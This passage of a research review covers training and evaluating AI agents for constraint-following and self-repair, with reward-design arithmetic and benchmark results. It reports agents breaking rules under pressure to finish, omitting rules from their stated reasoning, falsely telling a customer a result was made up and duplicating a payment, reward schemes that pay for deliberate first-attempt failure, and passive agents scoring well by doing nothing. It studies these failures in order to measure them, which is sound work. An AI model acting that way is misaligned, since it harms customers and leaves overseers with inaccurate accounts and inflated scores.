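Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from one attempt to the next; after training, it rose by 4.4. Most of that improvement came from the model keeping its right answers. The share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 per cent. In programming, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of problems on which the model fixed a wrong answer nearly doubled, from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent, so the method can also teach a model to correct its mistakes.

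In theory, the bonus could reward a model for making mistakes. Two right answers earn 1 + 1 = 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, which makes the second total larger. If the training credits the first attempt with the whole sum, the model would do best to fail first and then correct itself. The results show little sign of this. First-attempt accuracy rose in mathematics and fell by only 1.3 points in programming.

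SCoRe trained models to revise single answers without feedback. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, trained models to repair tool calls. They took correct trajectories and broke one call in each, for example by corrupting an argument or substituting another tool. A language model supplied the tool's error message and a short diagnosis, which human annotators edited. Each of the roughly 5,000 training examples contained a faulty call, a diagnosis and the original correct call.

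The reward depended on how well the model's diagnosis, tool calls and final message matched the reference. The calls had to match exactly, in any order, and the reward fell if the model left out a required part or made extra calls. On about 1,000 test cases with planted errors, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's repair rate from 0.7 to 4.7 per cent with one try, and from 6.8 to 26.4 per cent when the model had five tries and only one had to succeed. The best of the three trained models repaired only 14.9 per cent of cases with one try.

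All three models also improved by 2 to 4.5 points on the multi-turn part of BFCL. That score combines making correct calls the first time with recovering from wrong ones. Su and colleagues did not separately measure whether the models followed stated constraints, so the effect on instruction following is unknown.

### Clean examples can teach repair too

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning*, trained their model, Tool-MVR, to imitate two sets of examples, without any reward. The first set contained 11,765 tool-use trajectories that GPT-4 had generated and checked at each step. The second contained 3,625 examples of correcting an error. To make these, they let a model continue from a random point in a verified trajectory, and when it went wrong, GPT-4 used the tool's feedback to explain the error and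 plan a correction.

They tested repair on RefineToolBench, a new set of 910 planted errors, and general tool use on StableToolBench, an existing benchmark. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B as percentages. ToolBench is an older training set. By their analysis, about 74 per cent of its trajectories contain faults.

| Training examples | Errors corrected | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
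| None | 35.4 | 54.8 |
| ToolBench | 9.1 | 59.9 |
| Verified trajectories | 50.4 | 76.2 |
| Verified trajectories and repairs | 58.9 | 83.8 |

Training on ToolBench raised task completion by 5 points but reduced the correction rate by about three-quarters. Measuring only task completion would have missed this drop, perhaps partly because the model used a search procedure that could back up and try a different call.

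Training on verified trajectories alone raised the correction rate by 15 points, and adding repair examples raised it by another 8.5. Much of the ability to repair a tool call therefore seems to come from knowing how to make a correct one. The figures may overstate Tool-MVR's performance, because GPT-4 helped create both the training repairs and the test errors, and then judged the results. The experiments also did not measure compliance with separately stated constraints.

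### Training both traits together

One of the experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues comes close to training both traits. They trained models with constraints in one of two places. Some prompts stated the constraint along with the request. In others, the model saw a finished answer, and a later message asked it to rewrite that answer to meet a constraint. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFBench's constraints, in per cent:

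| Training prompts | Test: constraint in the request | Test: constraint in a later message |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint in the request | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Constraint in a later message | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Both kinds | 54.8 | 72.9 |

A model trained only on rewriting scored 11 points lower at meeting constraints on the first attempt than one trained only on that skill. Training on both skills gave the best score on both tests. On IFEval's constraints, however, it scored 2.5 points lower on one test and 0.7 lower on the other than training only on the skill being tested, so any trade-off was small.

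Rewriting on request resembles responding to a validator, because in both cases the model receives a new message about a specific requirement. It is not quite repair, though, since the first answer broke no constraint the model had been given.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses written feedback during training. It tests instruction following on IFEval and IFBench, which involve no tool errors. The recovery training in Bench2Robust barely changed success with working tools, but the success figure doesn't measure how many constraints the agent broke during the task.

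None of these studies directly measures the trade-off between instruction following and self-refinement in agents. A study could do so by training versions of the same model on different mixtures of the two skills, then reporting how often each version broke stated constraints during a run and how many of those violations it repaired.

### Does rewarding completion teach trial and error?

Ye and colleagues suggested that the models tested in CCTU may have exceeded their call limits because their training rewarded trial and error. But CCTU tested finished models, so it can't show what their training rewarded. The best evidence comes from the group's earlier work on FTRL, the collection that supplied CCTU's questions.

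FTRL also includes 2,215 training tasks, each with its own tools that run locally and give consistent feedback. When a model makes *p* tool calls that solve *q* sub-questions, the reward is

reward = 2*q*/(*p* + 1)

The reward is 1 if the model solves one sub-question in one call and 0.5 if it takes three. Wasted calls lower the reward, but the formula doesn't require any particular route to the answer.

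This training raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's calls that solved a sub-question from 27.4 to 47.8 per cent, and the share of sub-questions it solved from 27.7 to 47.4 per cent. Ye and colleagues also trained the model with simpler rewards. When the reward was only *q*, the number of sub-questions solved, the model overused tools and its calls became much less precise. When the reward was *q*/*p*, the share of calls that succeeded, the model left tasks incomplete.

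This supports the hypothesis because only the reward differed between the runs. However, the runs used only one small model, and the tasks had no cap on calls, so the extra calls were wasteful but broke no constraint. CCTU's results could also have other explanations, such as the difficulty of keeping count or its prompt's instruction to keep retrying.

### A reward example

A reward that counts only success could encourage an agent to violate constraints. Suppose the agent can either plan carefully, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or probe by trying calls to see what happens, which succeeds with probability 0.7 but always breaks one constraint. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, probing earns more on average, so training will favour it.

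With a penalty *L* for each violation, probing scores 0.7 − *L*, while careful planning still scores 0.5 if it never breaks a constraint. In that case, probing scores higher only when *L* is below 0.2.

In practice, careful agents also make mistakes. If a careful attempt has a 0.4 chance of one violation, the average rewards are

careful = 0.5 − 0.4*L*

probing = 0.7 − *L*

The two are equal when 0.6*L* = 0.2, so the threshold rises to one third. The penalty also can't be too high. If the agent can decline the task for a reward of 0, it will prefer to do so when *L* is above 1.25, because 0.4*L* then exceeds 0.5.

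| *L* | Careful | Probing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Probing |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Probing |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Careful |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.30 | Careful |
| 1.50 | −0.10 | −0.80 | Declining |

For some tasks, careful planning is never the best choice, whatever the size of the penalty *L*. Suppose a harder task where careful planning succeeds with chance 0.2 and probing with chance 0.6, and the chances of a violation stay the same. Careful planning does better than probing only when *L* exceeds two thirds, but it already does worse than declining once *L* exceeds 0.5. So as *L* rises, the agent switches directly from probing to declining.

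A developer might want to penalize only the violations that the agent fails to repair, as CCTU's solve rate does. In the original example, if the agent repairs a share *r* of its violations, the average penalty per violation falls to *L*(1 − *r*). With *L* = 1, careful planning is the better choice only while *r* is below two thirds, so probing becomes worthwhile again as the agent gets better at repair. If the agent repairs every violation, the rewards return to 0.7 for probing and 0.5 for careful planning, however large *L* is.

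Splitting the penalty avoids this. If every violation reduces the reward by 0.4, and leaving it unrepaired takes off another 0.6, an agent that repairs everything earns 0.34 by planning carefully and 0.30 by probing. The gap is larger at lower repair rates, and the agent still has a reason to repair its mistakes. The right split depends on the task, and a manager who cares only about the result may not want to split the penalty at all. If a validator blocks every harmful call, probing gives that manager the right answer more often.

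### Longer reasoning and the constraints it affects

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that asking models to reason step by step usually made them worse at following instructions, even though they can use that reasoning to go through the constraints before answering. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench, whose instructions combine constraints that depend on each other. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6 to 90.2 per cent.

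Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 cases to find out why. Reasoning helped with some structural requirements, such as valid JSON, and with unusual word choices. It hurt when the model focused on the content and overlooked a simple limit, or when it added a helpful explanation the instructions ruled out.

They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. After reasoning, models usually gave less weight to the tokens that stated the constraints. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the answer worse.

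The drop in attention to the constraints fits the idea that reasoning distracts models from them, but doesn't prove it. Attention weights add up to 1, so a long passage of reasoning will tend to reduce the weight on everything before it, even if the model isn't distracted. The larger drop in the failed cases is better evidence, although it is only a correlation. Reasoning length had no meaningful relationship with compliance, which counts against the simple view that more reasoning means more distraction.

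In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) made a cleaner comparison by switching the built-in thinking mode of five Qwen3 models on and off without changing the prompt. With thinking on, the share of IFEval prompts that each model fully satisfied fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. But 10 to 20 per cent of prompts switched between pass and fail, because thinking helped with some types of constraint and hurt with others. The table shows the change in pass rates in percentage points, including the range across four models from a second family, Hunyuan.

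| Type of constraint | Qwen3, all answers | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: counting or coordinating parts of the answer | +5.3 | +3.6 to +4.7 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision: exact details of form | −8.5 | −1.6 to −2.3 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral: no stable effect | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some difference between the groups was inevitable for those models. The Hunyuan results are a better test because the grouping was already fixed, and they show the same split.

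Answer length seems to explain much of the loss in precision. Answers were longer on average with thinking on, and a longer answer has more places for a stray comma or a wrong capital letter. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, most of the loss disappeared. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it can't establish that length was the cause.

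Models often discussed a constraint in their reasoning and then broke it in their answer. For planning constraints, the measured relevance of the reasoning to the constraint had almost no correlation with compliance (about 0.02).

In CCTU, thinking helped GPT-5.1 keep to caps on particular tools but made it exceed the cap on total calls more often, perhaps because it explored more. Thinking therefore may not help an agent keep to the clinic's cap on calls, even though the cap looks like a planning constraint that thinking might help with. Results from single answers may not carry over to agents whose extra reasoning can lead to extra calls.

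### Refinement that breaks satisfied constraints

A model that revises its answer to meet one constraint may break another. Li and colleagues tested a form of refinement in which models reasoned, answered, then reviewed the answer and revised it if necessary. Compared with reasoning alone, adding the review raised scores for 11 of 14 models on IFEval but lowered them for 10 of 14 on ComplexBench. Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6 points on IFEval, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 5.9 on ComplexBench.

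The score is the average share of constraints that an answer meets, so it can fall only if the revisions break more constraints than they fix. Some of the loss may be indirect, because ComplexBench also marks as failed every constraint that depends on a broken one.

SCoRe's results suggest that training can prevent much of this damage, at least in mathematics, where the model learned to leave most correct answers unchanged. But Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, and Li and colleagues tested only one, so their results don't show whether further rounds would break more constraints or restore the broken ones. In an agent, a validator can limit the risk by rechecking every constraint after each revision, including those the previous version met.

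## How to measure both traits in one evaluation

The training studies did not settle how the two traits trade off. An evaluator can measure both in the same runs by logging every violation as it happens, tracking each one to the end of the run, and scoring the task separately.

### What to record

Task scores can't distinguish the clinic's clean run from its repaired one, and they can hide many violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined customer-service runs that had passed τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Across three models, 27 to 78 per cent of these runs contained a violation, such as a broken company rule or a false statement to the customer. Excluding the runs with violations changed the models' ranking. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own, so the exact shares are uncertain.

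The log should be based on what the agent did, because the agent's own account can omit violations. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) analysed 6,743 cases in which an agent recommended a supplier without a required certificate. In 4.0 per cent of them, the agent never mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, and models that complied more often weren't reliably better at mentioning it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, a test of office agents, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ignore the agent's reasoning and reports when they score violations. They count a violation if either the tools' audit logs or the server's final state shows that the agent changed something it should have left alone.

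Checking the final state matters even when every call looks right. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 models on 555 business tasks, such as checkouts and support requests. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly took a payment of $15.50, sent a receipt, awarded loyalty points and logged the transaction. The simulated customer then asked for details that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly claimed that it had made up its earlier result, and later ran the whole sequence again, which left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The run passed the checks on the agent's calls, their order and its replies, and failed only the check on the final balance.

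Six measures cover most of what an evaluator needs:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean success | Solved runs without a violation, as a share of all runs |
| Eventual success | Solved runs in which the agent repaired every violation, including runs without any, as a share of all runs |
| Violation rate | Runs with at least one violation, as a share of all runs |
| Correction rate | Repaired violations, as a share of all violations |
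| Damage left behind | Runs that end with a harmful change still in place, as a share of all runs |
| Cost | Calls, tokens, money and time, including those spent on failed runs |

The evaluation should measure damage separately from task success, because a failed run can be harmless or disastrous. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites the finding that graders for web agents give a zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

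Models can differ much more in calls per complete recovery than in calls per run. In SecondChance, runs with repair guidance typically took 7 to 12 calls, whichever model made them. But when Dokme and colleagues divided all the calls, including those from failed runs, by the number of complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 21 calls per recovery and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 415.

### Two agents on 200 tasks

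In this example, two new agents, also called A and B, each attempt the same 200 tasks once and violate at most one constraint per run. Agent A has 80 runs without a violation and solves the task in 50 of them. It repairs the violation and solves the task in 30 of the other 120. Agent B has 40 runs without a violation and solves the task in 30 of them. It repairs the violation and solves the task in 60 of the other 160.

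| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 120/200 = 60% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Clean success | 50/200 = 25% | 30/200 = 15% |
| Eventual success | 80/200 = 40% | 90/200 = 45% |
| Repaired success, given a violation | 30/120 = 25% | 60/160 = 37.5% |

The last row is lower than the correction rate if an agent sometimes repairs its violation and then fails the task for another reason.

A leads on clean success by 10 points, with a standard error of about 4.0 points if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. B leads on eventual success by 5 points, with a standard error of about 4.9. Only A's lead is clearly larger than chance would explain, so an evaluator could say that A is better at clean success, but not that B is better at eventual success.

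Because both agents attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task can be more informative than comparing their totals. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solved. Suppose both agents eventually solve the same 70 tasks, A alone solves 10 and B alone solves 20. Equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 10 per cent of the time. If they instead share 75 solved tasks, A alone solves 5 and B alone solves 15, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. The totals are 80 for A and 90 for B in both cases, so evaluators should publish the result for each task.

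Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in CRM-Agent-Bench, five tasks ahead of Claude Opus 5. Of the tasks that only one of the two models solved, Flash solved 50 and Opus solved 45, a split that chance could easily produce. Flash also came first in two further rounds, which is better evidence for its lead than the first result.

### Comparing repair skill

It is tempting to use the gap between eventual and clean success as a measure of repair. In the example, the gap is 15 points for A and 30 for B. But it depends on both traits:

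eventual success − clean success = violation rate × repaired success, given a violation

For A this is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, and for B it is 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30. B's gap is twice as large partly because B breaks more constraints. If B halved its violation rate, its gap would fall to 15 points even though it still repaired the same share.

Dividing by the number of runs with a violation removes this problem but leaves another. A and B may make different mistakes, and some are harder to repair. Suppose each violation is either easy or hard:

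| Agent | Easy violations | Repaired and solved | Hard violations | Repaired and solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 18 (45%) | 80 | 12 (15%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| B | 120 | 54 (45%) | 40 | 6 (15%) | 60 of 160 (37.5%) |

The agents are equally good at repairing each kind of violation, but B looks much better overall because most of its violations are easy to repair. The 12.5-point difference would even pass the usual significance test, since its standard error is about 5.5.

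Shared checkpoints, as in SecondChance, solve this problem. The evaluator could save the state just after each of the 280 violations and have both agents continue from every saved state. Comparing each agent's results on its own errors and on the other's would also show whether agents are worse at repairing their own mistakes. The full runs are still necessary because the checkpoints don't show how often each agent would make those errors.

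Most studies include too few models to test for a trade-off between the two traits across models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two safety benchmarks. Among the first seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. CCTU tested nine models, so its scores can't establish that models generally gain one trait at the expense of the other.

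### Whether the agent hears about its violations

CCTU's validator reports every violation to the agent, so the correction rates in Ye and colleagues' paper measure how well an agent responds to a specific error message. A validator that records violations silently would measure whether the agent notices and repairs them by itself. On the τ²-bench errors in SecondChance, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24 per cent without help, 29 per cent when notified of an error, 37 per cent when given its location and 42 per cent with repair guidance. The other 11 models corrected none of these errors until they received repair guidance. A benchmark with detailed error messages could therefore make some agents look competent at repair even if they would fix nothing unprompted.

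An evaluator can measure both skills by running every task in two modes. In the silent mode, violating calls go through without a message, because a blocked call would alert the agent. In the other mode, the validator blocks these calls and sends the agent a message. The modes are identical until the first violation, so clean success and the violation rate should differ only by chance. Any difference in eventual success beyond chance comes from the validator. The silent mode needs a simulated environment, where violating calls do no real harm. A third mode, which lets the calls through but reports them, would separate the effect of the message from that of the block.

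The violation rate also depends on where the agent finds the constraint and how hard the surrounding program pushes it to finish. Unfinished-Bench has 97 office scenarios in which the agent can't fully reach its goal without breaking a rule. In one version the user states the rule, and in another it appears only in an internal document that the task points to. In the persistent condition, the program tells the agent not to stop until the work is done and sends it back up to six times if it does. These are the average violation rates of 12 open models, in per cent:

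| Where the rule appears | Ordinary run | Persistent run |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Internal document | 32.2 | 43.6 |

In 99.1 per cent of the persistent runs that violated a document's rule, the relevant section had appeared in a tool result, so the agents had usually seen the rule. A test that puts every constraint in the user's message could therefore greatly underestimate how often an agent breaks rules at a company that keeps them in a handbook. The evaluation should put constraints where they will appear in deployment and use the same instructions about persistence that the deployed agent will receive.

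### Passive agents

An agent that does very little breaks few constraints. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested phone-operating agents at moments when the next tap could do harm. In one case, the user wants to download a song, and the screen offers a paid subscription. Asking the user is safe and subscribing is unsafe, but an agent may also tap somewhere irrelevant. These are the results for two of the eight models, in per cent:

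| Model | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 |

AutoGLM took unsafe actions slightly less often than Gemini, but it chose the safe action in fewer than a fifth of the cases. Its low rate of harm would probably rise if it became better at operating the phone.

In CRM-Agent-Bench, a model's rank for obeying prohibitions can differ widely from its rank for overall success. In 165 of the benchmark's tasks, the agent must avoid certain calls, arguments or changes to protected records, and a forbidden call counts as a violation even if the tool rejects it. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest compliance rate, at 95.2 per cent, but ranked 14th of 16 on overall success. It also made the fewest tool calls, at 2.09 per task.

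| Model | Prohibitions respected | Full success on the same 165 tasks | Success on all 555 tasks | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 95.2 | 59.4 | 65.6 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.1 | 72.7 | 83.6 | 1 |

Nemotron's lead in compliance amounts to only five tasks, so it may be chance. Its low number of calls suggests passivity but doesn't prove it. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden call because it decided against it, did too little to reach that point, or never had access to the tool. The comparison does clearly show that respecting prohibitions is a poor guide to whether an agent finishes the work. Across all 16 models, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2 per cent of the runs on these tasks but met all the requirements in only 66.8 per cent.

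Control runs can help identify passive agents. Unfinished-Bench includes a version of each scenario without the rule, in which the same action is allowed. The model gpt-oss-20b acted least often in these controls and often used no work tool, so some of its apparent compliance came from not doing the task. Sah and colleagues use controls similarly when measuring repair. Without them, the recovery rate in UndoBench's main experiment would be 39.0 per cent instead of 46.7, because it would include tasks that the agents couldn't do even under normal conditions.

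Clean success gives a passive agent no credit as long as solving the task requires action, but some benchmarks include tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent scores 38 per cent on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 per cent on its retail tasks. In some of the airline tasks, the user asks for a refund that the rules forbid, and an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. Every evaluation should include a do-nothing agent so that readers can see how much of a score requires no skill.

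Sometimes stopping is the right response, as in the Unfinished-Bench scenarios. Clean success would be zero both for an agent that stops and reports the conflict and for one that breaks the rule, so the evaluator needs a separate category for justified stops. *BARC-Bench* (2026), for example, labels each run as a safe completion, a deferral or unsafe. A run counts as a deferral only if the agent asks the user for clarification or a decision and has done nothing unsafe beforehand.

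### Choosing a measure for the deployment

If a coding agent works in a sandbox and a developer can discard bad results, the most important measures are whether the agent eventually succeeds and how much time and how many tokens it uses. As long as the sandbox contains the damage and tests check the final code, a violation that the agent repairs only adds to the time and tokens used. A developer who can run the agent several times and keep the best result may also want to know how often at least one attempt succeeds.

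For an agent that handles customers' accounts and payments, the most important measure is the damage it leaves behind, followed by clean success. The agent gets only one attempt at a customer's request, so consistency matters more than the best of several tries. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports both consistency and best-of-three results on 134 assistant tasks. Kimi-K2.7-Code solved 70.9 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 67.9 per cent for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 solved 53.7 per cent in all three attempts, compared with 51.5 per cent for Kimi. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a ranking, although the differences here amount to only three or four tasks.

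Rare damage also adds up. An agent that leaves damage in 2 per cent of its runs has about a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 independent runs. Even 200 test runs with no damage wouldn't rule out rare damage, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent.

The evaluation should score damage separately from task completion. LiveClawBench combines the two in its safety tasks by subtracting a deduction for each violation from the completion reward, with a minimum of zero. If the deduction for leaking a file is 0.3, an agent that finishes the task but leaks the file scores 0.7, the same as one that safely completes 70 per cent of the work. Once the score reaches zero, further damage doesn't lower it.

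For a task with a strict limit on calls, the best measure is eventual success within the limit, counting every call the agent spends on mistakes and repairs. Neither clean success alone nor eventual success without a limit shows how many extra calls the agent needs. The evaluator should therefore run the same tasks with no spare calls, then with one, two and more, and report the success rate for each. An operator could then choose the smallest limit at which the agent is reliable enough, or a different agent if the limit is fixed.
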